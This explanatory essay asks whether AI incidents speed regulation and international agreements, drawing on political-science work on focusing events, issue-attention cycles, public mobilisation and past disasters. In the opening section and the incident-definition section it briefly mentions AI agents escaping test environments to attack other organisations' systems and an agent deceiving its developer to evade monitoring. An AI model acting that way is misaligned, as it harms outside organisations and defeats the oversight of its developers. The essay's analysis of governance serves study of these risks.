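# Public mobilisation after technological harm, and whether AI incidents speed democratic and global reform

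## The claim that harm brings reform

Many people who follow artificial intelligence (AI) expect governments to regulate it, and to cooperate over it, only after it has visibly hurt someone. They reason from older technologies, because legislators wrote many of the safety rules for ships, medicines and aircraft after people had died. Whether they are right has become a more pressing question since July 2026, when reports began to appear of AI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, using tools such as a browser or a computer) breaking out of test environments and attacking other organisations' systems.

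The strong form of the claim is that a visible AI disaster will force governments to act. People who hold it usually cite Chernobyl, the Soviet nuclear power plant where a reactor exploded in April 1986. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, recalled that the head of one AI company had privately called a disaster on that scale the best case, "because that would get governments to regulate", according to NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*. The remark is second-hand and its speaker unnamed, so it is evidence only of what some people in the industry believe. The same idea had already appeared in a newspaper headline, Cuthbertson's (2025) *It's going to take a catastrophic event for AI safety to be taken seriously*.

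People who invoke Chernobyl make different predictions. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work on neural networks, expects an AI-powered attack on energy systems that knocks out power grids or the world's financial system for an extended period. World leaders would then "sit up and take notice", he said in an interview quoted by Landymore (2026), in *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout"*. Russell's unnamed executive went further and predicted regulation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a response that is stronger still, in which governments shut down a dangerous AI system, recognise it as an early sign of worse to come, and the United States and China agree to restrict the size of new training runs. The scenario illustrates why verification might matter, and it assumes that the two countries can reach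 an agreement. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reports that many people expect a limited disaster to bring global cooperation, and disputes the idea with a mathematical model of an arms race.

The weak form of the claim is that harm makes reform more likely when other conditions hold. Thomas Birkland, a political scientist who studies disasters and political agendas, comes close to this view in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (2019), a conference paper he labels a work in progress. He writes that a sudden disaster may break a deadlock or speed up an existing trend, but is not guaranteed to change anything. Under the weak form, people who want reform can't just wait for a disaster, as they could under the strong form, because much depends on what has been prepared beforehand.

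### From event to agreement

Between a harmful event and a treaty lie several steps, and each can fail separately.

1. An event occurs. An AI system does harm, or nearly does, and somebody shows that the system was the cause. Specialists call this attribution: establishing what caused a harm and who is responsible for it.
2. The event gets attention from journalists, the public and officials, all of whom have other things to think about.
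3. People mobilise. They turn private concern into organised action such as protest, lawsuits, lobbying or voting on the issue.
4. Legislators, regulators or courts turn the pressure into national law.
5. Governments reach an international agreement, or else treat the event as one more reason to compete.

A chain like this is less likely to succeed than it seems. If each of the four steps after the event has an 80 per cent chance of succeeding once the previous step has succeeded, the whole chain succeeds about 41 per cent of the time. If each step has a 50 per cent chance, the figure is about 6 per cent. These odds are invented, and nobody knows the real ones for AI, but they show how someone could correctly predict that a disaster will shock the public but wrongly expect it to produce a treaty.

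Politics also does not always follow this order. Officials sometimes regulate on expert advice without a public movement, and governments sometimes sign a treaty before writing the national law to carry it out.

### Kingdon's three streams

The best-known account of how attention becomes policy is John Kingdon's. Kingdon, an American political scientist, interviewed people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington and published the result in 1984 as *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), in *Multiple streams analysis*, explain that he rejected the tidy picture in which a policymaker finds a problem, officials work out possible solutions and the policymaker picks the best one. He thought that these things go on separately, in three "streams":

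- The problem stream holds the matters that compete for policymakers' attention.
- The proposal stream (Kingdon's own term is the policy stream) holds the ideas that researchers, officials, legislative staff and interest groups pass around, often for years, until they seem workable, affordable and acceptable.
- The politics stream consists of who is in office, what organised interests want, and what politicians take the national mood to be.

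Major change becomes possible in a policy window, a short period when a recognised problem, a ready proposal and favourable politics coincide. A policy entrepreneur is a person or group that prepares a proposal and pushes for it when a window opens.

Whether harm brings reform can depend on whether a proposal is ready and whether the minister in charge wants to regulate. In an invented case, a fault in the software that sets drug doses at a large hospital injures forty patients in March. A patients' group has spent three years on a draft rule requiring a pharmacist to approve every dose the software suggests, and civil servants have already costed it. The health minister faces an election in the autumn and wants to look firm. The group's director takes the draft to the minister in the first week, and the rule is law by June. If there were no draft, the minister would announce an inquiry,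 a bank would fail in May, and nobody would be asking about drug doses by the time the inquiry reported. If the draft existed but the minister had just promised to cut regulation, the minister would probably decline to adopt it.

Most windows for reform close unused, according to Cairney and Zahariadis, because attention moves quickly and workable proposals take a long time to develop. They add that policymakers may keep their attention on a problem only when they know that a solution already exists. If so, officials without a proposal have nothing to adopt and a reason to lose interest in the problem.

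Birkland calls Kingdon's scheme "entirely retrodictive", meaning that it explains events after they happen but does not forecast them. Researchers have applied it in hundreds of studies, but DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis acknowledge in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity* that critics complain these researchers share its vocabulary without agreeing on what the words mean. The scheme works best as a checklist of the conditions needed for reform.

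### Incidents, near misses and warning shots

An AI incident, broadly defined, is an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction causes harm or nearly does. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, and engineers can often recognise one within hours.

Two further terms concern how people react, so it takes longer to tell whether an event fits them. A warning shot is an event that falls short of the worst outcome but makes a larger future danger believable to the public or to governments. Some writers keep the term for actual catastrophes, while others apply it to anything that raises concern. A focusing event is a sudden, uncommon, harmful event that the public and policymakers learn of at about the same time. Birkland prefers the term "potential focusing event" because nobody can know beforehand how much attention an event will draw.

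*During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) sets out his full definition, which has two features that matter for AI. An event can qualify by revealing only the possibility of future harm, as a near miss does. But the harm, actual or possible, has to fall on a particular place or community. DeLeo and colleagues argue that COVID-19 did not fit the definition, although it had killed more than two million people by the time they published, because experts had expected a pandemic, it came on gradually, and it was everywhere. AI harms that build up slowly, such as lost jobs or thousands of unfair automated decisions, would seem not to fit for similar reasons, however large they grow.

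Official definitions of an AI incident still differ, mainly over near misses. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) counts only actual harm as an incident and calls an event that "could plausibly lead" to harm an "AI hazard" (*Name it to tame it*). If an AI agent escaped from a test and entered a water company's control network, but an engineer disconnected it before it did any damage, the OECD definition would class the event as a hazard. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the OECD's wording with the other definitions now in force.

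- For the OECD, this is a hazard.
- Under the European Union's AI Act it is probably not a "serious incident", because that term mostly requires realised harm, such as a death or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.
- The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, would accept it, because its definition includes "near harm".
- California's law on the most advanced models, SB 53, counts loss of control only when somebody dies or suffers injury. If the agent had deceived its developer in order to evade monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and in a way that materially raised catastrophic risk, the developer would have to report it within fifteen days even though nobody was hurt.

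New York has adopted California's definition of a safety incident. An earlier version of New York's law tied the term to much greater harm, such that at least a hundred people were killed or seriously injured or damage reached a billion dollars. Under that threshold, regulators would be told about almost no incidents except catastrophes.

The strong form of the claim depends on the word "disaster", which the OECD also defines. According to a summary by the trade body techUK, an AI disaster is a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may test or exceed its ability to cope using its own resources. Hinton's blackout would meet this definition, but the water company's problems that afternoon would not.

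### What counts as reform

Democratic reform makes those who build or use a technology more answerable to citizens, through laws, courts, regulators or elections. Global governance reform creates or strengthens agreements, bodies or rules among states, from a channel for notifying one another of accidents to a binding treaty. Either can happen without the other. A parliament may give injured people the right to sue an AI company while its government joins no AI treaty, and two governments may set up a hotline that they keep secret from voters.

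Hearings, open letters and summit declarations belong in neither category. They may help reform along, but they do not themselves impose new duties on companies. This distinction is easy to miss in a busy period. In late September 2026 governments were mostly "debating, drafting and waiting", according to *AI: Governments Frozen in the AI Headlights* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter that draws on reporting by The New York Times. Some measures are borderline. The OECD's *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents*, for example, gives countries a common way to report incidents but leaves each free to respond according to its own policies.

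Even a new statute may change little. DeLeo and colleagues warn that a law passed after a disaster does not prove that legislators learned from it, since many such laws only give more money to existing institutions and programmes. It is more useful to ask who must now act differently and who can enforce that.

### Why remembered disasters mislead

Most people can name a disaster that led to a law, but far fewer can name a disaster that led to nothing or a safety law that no disaster prompted. Judgements based on famous cases are therefore skewed. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a study followed 400 industries for ten years each.

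| | Major safety law | No major safety law | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industries with a disaster | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Industries without a disaster | 30 | 270 | 300 |

In this example, a disaster doubles the chance of a law from 10 to 20 per cent, so the weak form of the claim is true, but the strong form is false because four in five disasters brought no law. Disasters were not necessary either, since 30 of the 50 laws came without one. People remember only the 20 disasters that were followed by a law, and from those cases alone they could not tell whether every disaster produces one.

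Research can have the same gap. *Risky Artificial Intelligence* (Lupo, 2023) begins its abstract with "The history of high-tech regulation is a path studded with incidents" and examines how regulation developed after them. That approach can show how accidents led to rules, but it cannot supply the other three numbers. DeLeo and colleagues observe that school shootings in the United States capture attention and space on the political agenda but do not often lead to policy change, so they would go in the second cell of the top row.

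For AI, even the number of events is uncertain. The OECD's incident monitor draws its cases from reputable news media, and other public databases also take submissions from readers, so an event that nobody noticed is unlikely to appear in any of them. Sidhu and colleagues add that AI has no widely adopted system for recording near misses, which mature high-risk industries record routinely. These databases therefore mostly list incidents that have already attracted attention, which makes them a biased sample for estimating how often AI incidents do so.

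Rules adopted before an incident are harder to spot because no dramatic event marks them. One small example is SymPy, an open-source program for symbolic mathematics. *Regulating the Machine Contributor* (2026) traces how its volunteers began discussing a rise in poor AI-written code in October 2025 and adopted a policy early in 2026. Weeks later, on 12 February, an AI agent submitted code, and the volunteers found that their policy covered people using AI but not an agent working alone. One of them proposed a revision the next day. The incident improved an existing rule, although a few volunteers face no lobbyists and can change their rules quickly.

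Governments have also acted before harm occurred, on a much larger scale. Twelve of them, including the United States and the Soviet Union, signed the Antarctic Treaty in December 1959. It bans military bases, weapons tests and nuclear explosions on the continent, and allows the parties to inspect one another's stations. No disaster had happened there. The nearest thing to a battle was in 1952, when Argentine troops fired over the heads of a British party at Hope Bay. The governments had recently cooperated successfully on science during the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58, and they preferred not to fight over their rival territorial claims. The Outer Space Treaty opened for signature in January 1967, before anyone had placed nuclear weapons in orbit or on the Moon, and prohibits states from doing so.

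Fear played a part in the second case. The Cuban missile crisis had happened little more than four years earlier, and an American nuclear test high above the Pacific in July 1962 had damaged several satellites. But no orbiting weapon had hurt anyone, so the two treaties are good evidence that states can agree on limits before a disaster, though weaker evidence that they will do so over AI. Under both treaties, governments agreed to forgo things they had not built or had little immediate use for, whereas limits on AI would affect a technology in which governments and companies have already invested heavily.

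## How an event reaches the political agenda and fades from it

A disaster can lead to reform only if officials pay attention to it for long enough to act. Political scientists call the matters that officials are seriously considering at a given time the "agenda", and it never has room for every problem. In *After Disaster* (1997), Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in the United States to find out which disasters reach the agenda. His 1998 article, *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, covers the role of organised groups in more detail.

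### What Birkland measured

Birkland tracked how much the agenda grew after each event, using news coverage and testimony to congressional committees, and looked for effects over the following two years. In his account, which he summarised in lecture slides, *The Politics of Natural and Unnatural Hazards* (2005), the growth in attention depends on five things:

- how heavily the news media cover the event;
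- how many people it kills and how much damage it does;
- its scope, meaning how many people it might reasonably affect;
- how many people and groups speak up about it;
- their tone, meaning their attitude to existing policy.

Most of the events changed which issues dominated debate in their field. The later effects varied widely, and Birkland attributed this to the type of event and to how groups in each field had organised beforehand.

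Birkland later acknowledged that his numbers measured the amount of discussion but not its content. He also warned that scholars tend to study fields where disasters are common, so their results may not apply where disasters are rare.

### Earthquakes and hurricanes

American earthquakes have repeatedly changed policy. After the Long Beach earthquake of 1933 wrecked schools, California passed the Field Act, which required safer school buildings. After the San Fernando earthquake of 1971, the state passed laws on hospitals and on building near faults. In 1977 Congress created a national programme to reduce earthquake hazards, but it did not create an equivalent for windstorms until 2004. Birkland found only one hurricane, Andrew in 1992, that influenced state policy as much as the major earthquakes did.

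The congressional testimony helps to explain the gap. Witnesses who named a particular earthquake mostly talked about disaster relief, while those who named none talked about the national programme for reducing earthquake hazards. At hurricane hearings, witnesses talked about relief whether or not they named a particular hurricane. Earthquake prevention therefore had a group of advocates who argued for it whether or not an earthquake had just happened.

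They were mainly seismologists and structural engineers. They had founded a professional society in 1906, the year of the San Francisco earthquake, and by the 1970s they had allies in the Senate and the support of President Carter's science adviser, Frank Press. They were part of what specialists call a policy community, the officials, experts and interest groups who deal with a subject year after year. Birkland describes natural disasters as a field of "policies without publics", in which hardly any citizens campaign and progress depends on experts.

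Earthquakes and hurricanes differ in ways besides their policy communities. Nobody can forecast an earthquake, which adds to the dread, whereas people can flee a hurricane. Engineers can strengthen buildings against earthquakes, but protecting a coastline often means telling owners where they may not build. Big earthquakes also kept striking California, which gave the state practice in responding. Because of these differences, the comparison can't show how much the organised experts contributed by themselves. It does fit Kingdon's view that a ready proposal matters, because the experts had theirs before the next earthquake.

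### Expanding and containing an issue

People who dislike an existing policy usually want a dispute over it to reach a larger audience, while people who benefit from it usually want a smaller one. After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, environmental groups appeared before congressional committees more often and named particular spills. Birkland recounts that oil companies' representatives appeared less often and, when they did, talked about oil spills in general. Pictures of oiled animals in a wilderness were hard to counter, and the spill ended a fourteen-year deadlock over legislation.

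The nuclear industry behaved differently after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. Its representatives came to Congress more often and were willing to discuss the accident. The reactor had done no visible damage and, by all accounts, had killed nobody, so they could present the accident as a success in which layers of backup systems had prevented a catastrophe. An AI company that stopped a runaway agent before it did harm could make the same case.

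Birkland cites evidence from the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones that the American nuclear industry had lost its protected position in Washington by 1974, before the Three Mile Island accident that many people blame for its decline. Supporters and opponents of nuclear power had also hardened their views well before the accident, which did little to resolve their dispute.

### Attention without learning

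Birkland at first thought an event would help policymakers see what had gone wrong. It would supply new information and narrow the argument to a few likely causes and remedies. By 2019 he considered that account "at best incomplete".

The attacks of 11 September 2001 brought old proposals back onto the political agenda. The hijackers had carried small weapons through airport screening and forced their way into cockpits, and Congress dealt with both screening and cockpit doors. Specialists also put forward many other ideas for aviation security, including better bomb detectors and tighter controls on airport workers. Most of these ideas were old. In criminal law, Congress passed the USA Patriot Act before the commission that investigated the attacks had been created. The political right had wanted many of the act's provisions for years.

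After two students murdered thirteen people at Columbine High School in 1999, politicians and journalists blamed guns, video games, music, parents and much else. Congress legislated on harsher penalties for school shooters and on money for school security and violence prevention, which were measures it had the power to take and could agree on. The resulting laws are a poor guide to what caused the shooting.

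Birkland now expects explanations of an event to multiply in the first days, before most are rejected as unconstitutional, unworkable or politically hopeless. Reformers have an incentive to push many ideas quickly, while their opponents can wait for attention to pass. He suggests that if everyone could see exactly which policy an event supported, the people who stood to lose might resist harder, so greater clarity would not necessarily help reformers.

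### Why a small accident can cause great alarm

The number of deaths is a poor guide to how much an event will worry people. In *Perception of Risk* (*Science*, 1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic explained this by treating an accident as a signal of possible future harm. A train crash that kills many people may disturb few beyond their families and friends, because trains are well understood and known to crash occasionally. A small accident in a poorly understood system, such as a nuclear reactor, can alarm a whole country if people take it as a sign of worse to come. Slovic found that this signal value was greatest for hazards that people dreaded and that seemed new or mysterious.

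Such a reaction can be reasonable, as an invented example shows. Suppose you think there is a 90 per cent chance that a new kind of plant is safe, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident each year, and a 10 per cent chance that it is dangerous, with a yearly chance of 1 in 20. An accident in the first year should raise your estimate that the plant is dangerous from 10 to about 85 per cent, even if nobody was hurt. One more train crash should hardly change your view of trains, because thousands are already on record.

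People may also infer more from an event than the evidence warrants. In *Focusing Attention, Defocusing Policy*, Galanis, Ricchiuti and Tippet (2026) model voters who treat a climate disaster as evidence about a hidden hazard and give it too much weight. They argue that the extra concern may still not lead to policy. After severe windstorms hit western Europe in 1990, public concern rose in the most exposed countries, but over the next decade those countries passed climate legislation more slowly than the others.

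Roger Kasperson, Slovic and colleagues extended the idea from individuals to society in 1988, in *The Social Amplification of Risk*. In their account, news of a hazard passes through journalists, scientists, officials, campaigners and friends, each of whom may make it sound more or less serious. The public reaction can then cause further damage. In Goiânia, Brazil, in 1987, scavengers opened an abandoned radiotherapy machine, and the caesium inside killed four people and contaminated about 250. More than 100,000 people queued to be checked for radiation, and buyers elsewhere in Brazil shunned the region's goods, even those that had been nowhere near the caesium. The same process can also lead people to pay too little attention to a familiar hazard such as smoking.

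AI news already spreads this way. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a blog post in which the AI Incident Database wrote that deepfake fraud (fraud using AI-made imitations of real people) was "now a default business model". Four days later, *The Guardian* reported in a headline that a "study" had found such fraud "on an industrial scale". Calling this "amplification" can mislead, because it implies that the true size of the risk is known, which is not the case for most AI harms.

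Evidence from disasters suggests that slow harms attract much less attention than sudden ones. *Hurricanes and hashtags* (Arnold, Dewhurst and colleagues, 2020) cites research on American television news which estimated that a flood has to kill 674 times as many people as a volcano to receive equivalent coverage, and a famine 38,920 times as many. The paper's own analysis of Twitter found that a hurricane in the top wind category drew 4.6 times as much attention as one in the lowest category that did the same damage and killed as many people.

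### How attention fades

In *Up and Down with Ecology*, a 1972 essay on environmental politics, the economist Anthony Downs described the usual course of public interest as an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages.

1. A problem exists, and may be serious, but only experts and a few groups care about it.
2. A dramatic event leads to what Downs called "alarmed discovery", and people are confident that society can fix the problem.
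3. They learn what a solution would cost, and that some of them benefit from the arrangements causing the problem.
4. Interest declines as people become discouraged or bored, and another issue reaches its second stage.
5. The problem receives only occasional attention, although any agencies and programmes created earlier may carry on working.

An AI incident might reach the third stage when customers discover that a safety rule would slow down or remove a tool they use every day. Downs thought that only some issues go through the cycle, most likely those that hurt a minority, benefit many others or powerful people, and become dull once the drama is over. Birkland's version is somewhat more hopeful because reformers may secure lasting changes before interest fades.

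Arnold and colleagues measured how quickly attention to hurricanes faded, using about a tenth of all tweets from 2009 to 2019. For each storm, they counted uses of its hashtag over the following year and the number of days it took to reach 90 per cent of that total. It typically took one to four days, but it took 15 for Hurricane Harvey, which flooded Houston in 2017, and 175 for Hurricane Maria, which struck Puerto Rico the same year and killed more than 3,000 people.

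Hurricane Maria was the deadliest storm in the study, yet use of its hashtag peaked at only about a ninth of the level for Hurricane Irma, which hit Florida the same month. People kept mentioning Maria because the crisis continued. The comparison is imperfect because the study counted only tweets in English, and Maria had knocked out 95 per cent of Puerto Rico's mobile phone masts. A fall in tweets does not show that officials have lost interest, but it does suggest how soon a campaign needs another way to keep them interested.

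Luck also affects which events get attention. Amber Boydstun and colleagues compared pairs of similar events where only one became a "media storm", a burst of heavy coverage lasting at least a week. According to UC Davis' *What Is a Media Storm?*, they found that a storm needs a dramatic event, a connection with current debates or recent news, and room on the news agenda. If a serious AI failure happened in the week of a general election, election coverage could leave no room for it.

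Even heavy attention to an event may not change people's opinions. Scientific American reported that posts about climate change rose sharply in affected areas in the three weeks after each of 18 hurricanes. But Hurricane Helene, which killed more than 250 people in the United States in 2024, changed neither people's views on climate change nor their willingness to vote for stricter climate policies, according to the University of Gothenburg's *Climate attitudes unchanged before and after Hurricane Helene* (2026).

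### Slow and repeated harms

COVID-19 dominated the political agenda even though it did not fit Birkland's definition of a focusing event. DeLeo and colleagues counted references to new diseases in the Congressional Record and *The New York Times* for every quarter from 1995 to the third quarter of 2020, and compared them with the number of cases in each outbreak. They estimated that an extra 1.7 million COVID-19 cases (one standard deviation) was associated with almost 70 per cent more entries in the Record and over 300 per cent more newspaper stories. They read these percentages directly from the coefficients of a negative binomial regression. Exponentiating the coefficients, as is usual, would give larger increases, including about a doubling in the Record. Because the data cover only nine months of the pandemic, the exact figures matter less than the finding that no earlier outbreak drew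 nearly as much attention.

Congress passed eleven laws on COVID-19 between March and August 2020, including a $2 trillion relief package. The laws paid for tests, treatment, wages and loans, but none sought to prevent another pandemic. DeLeo and colleagues thought deeper reform might follow once the emergency had passed, and governments did adopt a pandemic agreement in 2025. But while a crisis continues, relief can use up the time and money that prevention would need.

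DeLeo and colleagues propose sorting such events by how fast cases build up and how long the effects last.

| | Effects last weeks or a few months | Effects last many months or years |
|---|---|---|
| Cases build up slowly | Ebola outbreaks of the 1990s and 2000s: little attention from American policymakers | Avian influenza: officials had time to prepare |
| Cases build up fast | SARS in 2003: a sharp rise in attention that soon faded | COVID-19: repeated chances to legislate, used mainly for relief |

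The American response to avian influenza is encouraging for anyone worried about a slow build-up of AI harm. The disease never caused a pandemic, but the prospect of one led officials to revise their emergency arrangements and vaccine liability law. They acted on indicators (statistics that track a problem over time) without waiting for a disaster.

When similar events keep happening, attention may grow or shrink. Kingdon found that all the experts who mentioned air crashes to him did so in 1979, after two bad crashes within a year. A single crash may look like a fluke until a second one soon afterwards makes it look like part of a trend. DeLeo and colleagues cite research in which policy changed after several disasters but seldom after just one. Birkland, however, suspects that events may stop focusing attention once they become frequent.

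Some recent work supports that suspicion. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* compares Google searches for 18 hurricanes, six before the pandemic, six during it and six after. Searches were significantly lower in both later periods. The paper attributes this to misinformation, polarisation and the volume of information, which it argues have weakened the power of any event, and of the stories told about it, to hold the public's interest. The data do not establish that explanation, because six storms in each period is a small sample when interest varies so much between hurricanes, and people may have started looking for storm news somewhere other than Google.

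A reasonable guess is that repetition helps reformers when incidents come close together and seem to share a correctable fault. It probably hurts them when each incident looks like the last and people have come to see such incidents as normal.

### What counts of AI incidents can show

During the pandemic, milestones such as the first 100,000 deaths drew more attention than individual cases. A stream of AI harms might reach the agenda in the same way, but only if somebody keeps a count that people can trust. Abraham and colleagues explain that current counts combine how often AI systems fail for a given amount of use, how much people use them, and how likely anyone is to report a failure.

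An invented example shows how badly this can mislead.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks done by AI agents | 1 million | 5 million |
| Harmful failures | 100 | 250 |
| Share that journalists report | 10 per cent | 20 per cent |
| Incidents in the database | 10 | 50 |
| Failures per million tasks | 100 | 50 |

The database shows a fivefold increase in recorded failures, although the risk per task has halved. The actual number of failures has still risen by 150 per cent, and the lower rate will be little comfort to someone harmed in the second year. The database doesn't provide the risk per task or the actual number of failures, and a legislator would want to know both.

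Self-driving cars offer a rare chance to check a press-based count of incidents against a better one, because California requires companies testing them to report every collision within ten days and their total mileage every year. Abraham and colleagues compared those collision reports with the self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database, which relies largely on news stories, from January 2019 to February 2025. The two counts were only weakly correlated, at 0.123, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no linear relationship. Allowing for late reporting did not improve the match much. Part of the mismatch may arise because the database also includes incidents outside California and some involving Teslas under human supervision.

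They then divided the number of incidents in the database by the miles the cars had driven. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the monthly number of incidents stayed flat while the number per million miles fell. The fall was not statistically significant, so it does not prove that the cars became safer, but it shows that a flat count is compatible with a falling risk. By the same logic, a rising count need not mean that a technology is becoming more dangerous. A low count does not prove safety either, since journalists may have stopped reporting incidents that no longer seem new.

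People who want to act on a continuing harm also need to know whom to approach. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the company immediately suspended its self-driving operations and several states investigated. That case involved a single victim, date and company. Deepfake fraud has many more victims, and no regulator can recall the software because anonymous users have copied it thousands of times. Abraham and colleagues estimate that the risk from deepfakes rose in March 2022 and stayed high for the next 43 months. The date is approximate because they had no direct measure of use and relied on the popularity of deepfake programs among software developers. No single event in that period obliged a government to respond, and this may continue unless victims or their advocates create one, such as a lawsuit or the release of a well-documented tally of losses.

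## How people harmed by a technology become an organised public

Victims of deepfake fraud share a problem, but most have never met and few campaign. The economist Mancur Olson explained this sort of inaction in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). If a campaign succeeds, people benefit whether or not they helped, so each has a reason to leave the work to others, which economists call free riding.

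Imagine that a bank's software overcharges 10,000 customers by £50 each, and that a £20 donation from one of them would raise a campaign's chance of winning refunds by a tenth of a percentage point. The donation is worth £500 to the customers as a group (10,000 × £50 × 0.001) but only 5 pence to the customer who makes it. If all the customers think only about the money, none of them will donate.

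In *Emergence of interest groups on hazardous waste siting*, Williams and Payne (1985) reviewed research on the local groups that form to oppose waste sites. They noted that people may join out of commitment to a cause, even if it looks likely to fail. They also concluded that fear and discontent are not enough to create a group, because somebody also needs spare time, money and experience of organising.

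### Dewey's account of a public

The American philosopher John Dewey thought that people must understand what is affecting them before they can organise. In *The public and its problems*, Dewey (1927) treats a bargain between two merchants as private if only they feel its effects. If it seriously affects people who had no part in it, those people share an interest in controlling the effects, and Dewey called them a public. He gives the example of a blood feud, in which one man injures another, relatives join in, and the quarrel may last for generations, until the people caught up in it establish a procedure for settling such disputes.

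Dewey worried that modern industry had created publics whose members did not recognise what they had in common. During the First World War, American farmers borrowed to expand because food prices were high, and they still owed the money when their export markets collapsed. They knew they were in trouble but could hardly have traced all the causes. Dewey wrote that such consequences are "felt rather than perceived". Many victims of the Dutch and Australian benefit scandals were in a similar position for years, and job applicants rejected by the same software at fifty companies would be too.

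### Sudden grievances and moral shocks

By the late 1970s, many sociologists had stopped treating grievances as the main cause of protest. John McCarthy and Mayer Zald argued in 1977 that "there is always enough discontent in any society" to supply a movement with supporters, so its success depends on organisation and resources. Edward Walsh, a sociologist who studied the communities around Three Mile Island, thought this overlooked accidents. In 1981 he introduced the term "suddenly imposed grievances" for those an accident creates among people who had tolerated or ignored a hazard. He still considered earlier organising important.

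The sociologist James Jasper used the term "moral shock" for an event or piece of information that outrages people so much that they become inclined to protest, even if they know nobody in the movement. A moral shock can affect people who are in no danger themselves. Jasper and a colleague surveyed protesters and found that animal rights activists were less likely than anti-nuclear activists to say that family, friends or previous activism had brought them in. Recruitment without personal ties may matter for AI because victims of the same system often live far apart. But moral shocks do not reliably produce activists, and Wrenn (2013), in *Resonance of Moral Shocks in Abolitionist Animal Rights Advocacy*, notes that researchers have questioned their effectiveness.

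### The movement around Three Mile Island

After the accident on 28 March 1979, roughly 150,000 people left the area for days or weeks. The damaged reactor, Unit 2, never ran again. The long dispute that followed was mainly about Unit 1, the undamaged reactor beside it, which the owner wanted to restart.

Most people living near Three Mile Island had an opinion on the restart, but few took part in an organised response. Walsh and Warland (1983), in *Social Movement Involvement in the Wake of a Nuclear Accident*, found that only 5 per cent of residents were undecided, yet 87 per cent of opponents and 98 per cent of supporters did not participate. The most common reason, which slightly more than a quarter gave, was that they did not know of an active group. About a quarter fitted Olson's account of people acting in their own interests. The inactivity was therefore partly a failure of recruitment,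 which a better-known organisation might have reduced. Even so, the 13 per cent of opponents who did take part were a large share by the standards of most political causes.

The people who joined were more likely than their neighbours to be liberal, to follow politics and to have opposed nuclear power before the accident. At least one group already existed, as local campaigners had founded Three Mile Island Alert in 1977, according to the Clamshell Alliance, an anti-nuclear group. Other groups were new, including the Susquehanna Valley Alliance. Friends Journal's *Extracting Truth from Power* describes how two residents created it by recruiting activists and homeowners, because officials would not give them facts.

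*Differential Paths to Political Activism* (Cable, Walsh and Warland, 1988) compared four of the protest organisations. In two larger communities, many activists had protested before and recruited through their friends. In the other two, people with little in common except the accident formed alliances to deal with it. The two kinds of group still differed in their ideas and contacts two years later. An accident can evidently turn people into activists who would not otherwise have become involved, although previous campaigners make this easier.

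Opinion elsewhere in the country moved less than people often assume. In October 1978, before the accident, a Harris poll found that Americans opposed a nuclear plant in their own community by 56 to 35 per cent. *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island*, published in Resources, reports that the answers had hardly changed when pollsters repeated the question shortly after the accident. *Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI Warning Shots*, by contrast, describes a public that became much more concerned and successfully demanded regulation.

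Campaigners at Three Mile Island had mixed results. The Susquehanna Valley Alliance fought a plan to discharge radioactive water into the river, and the operator eventually evaporated the water instead. People Against Nuclear Energy wanted regulators to consider the psychological harm that restarting the Unit 1 reactor would cause, but the Supreme Court ruled unanimously in 1983 that environmental law did not require them to. Residents also voted heavily against the restart in a non-binding referendum, but Unit 1 was running again by the end of 1985. Many citizens then gave up, according to Three Mile Island Alert's *Shocking Disregard*.

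### Why the same disaster led to different protests

Chernobyl was a better test of whether a sudden grievance is enough to set off protest, because its fallout reached several countries within days. Koopmans and Duyvendak (1995), in *The Political Construction of the Nuclear Energy Issue*, counted the anti-nuclear protests that a national newspaper reported in each of four countries. Protests rose sharply in West Germany, rose slightly in France and Switzerland, and did not rise in the Netherlands.

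Less than a month before the Chernobyl disaster, 80,000 people demonstrated against a nuclear reprocessing plant at Wackersdorf in Bavaria. The West German campaigners already had the support of the main opposition party. The Dutch anti-nuclear movement, by contrast, had largely broken up after it failed to close two nuclear power stations in 1981. After the disaster, the Dutch government, which faced an election, quickly postponed its decision on building more, and only a few dozen people came to the rallies that followed.

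France and the Netherlands also received less radiation on average than West Germany, which weakens the comparison. But nobody could measure the differences reliably in the first weeks, and Germans held mass demonstrations at Brokdorf, where there was little fallout.

These studies suggest four conditions that help harmed people to become an organised public.

- **Identifiable victims.** People can name those who suffered, and the victims or their families know what happened to them.
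- **Somebody to blame who is within reach.** A court, regulator or voter can put pressure on that company or official.
- **An existing organisation.** It has members, lawyers or money before the event, and newcomers can find it.
- **A demand that the authorities can meet.** They have the power to do what the campaigners want, at a cost they will accept.

### England's exam grades, August 2020

The students who protested against their grades in 2020 had all four. The pandemic had led the British government to cancel A-levels, the exams that decide most university places in England. Teachers estimated each pupil's grade and ranked the pupils in each subject. Ofqual, the exams regulator, then used a statistical model to fit the ranking to the school's results in earlier years, so a school's poor record could lower an excellent pupil's grade. For very small classes, which are more common in private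 schools, the model relied on the teachers' estimates.

On 13 August, about 39 per cent of grades were lower than the teachers had estimated. Every student who had lost a grade, and perhaps a university place, knew it that morning. They could blame Ofqual and the education secretary, Gavin Williamson. Schools and teaching unions took their side, and Foxglove, a legal campaign group, supported a student who threatened to go to court. Their demand, to be given the teachers' grades, was simple to meet because Ofqual already had them. Scotland's government had just abandoned a similar system.

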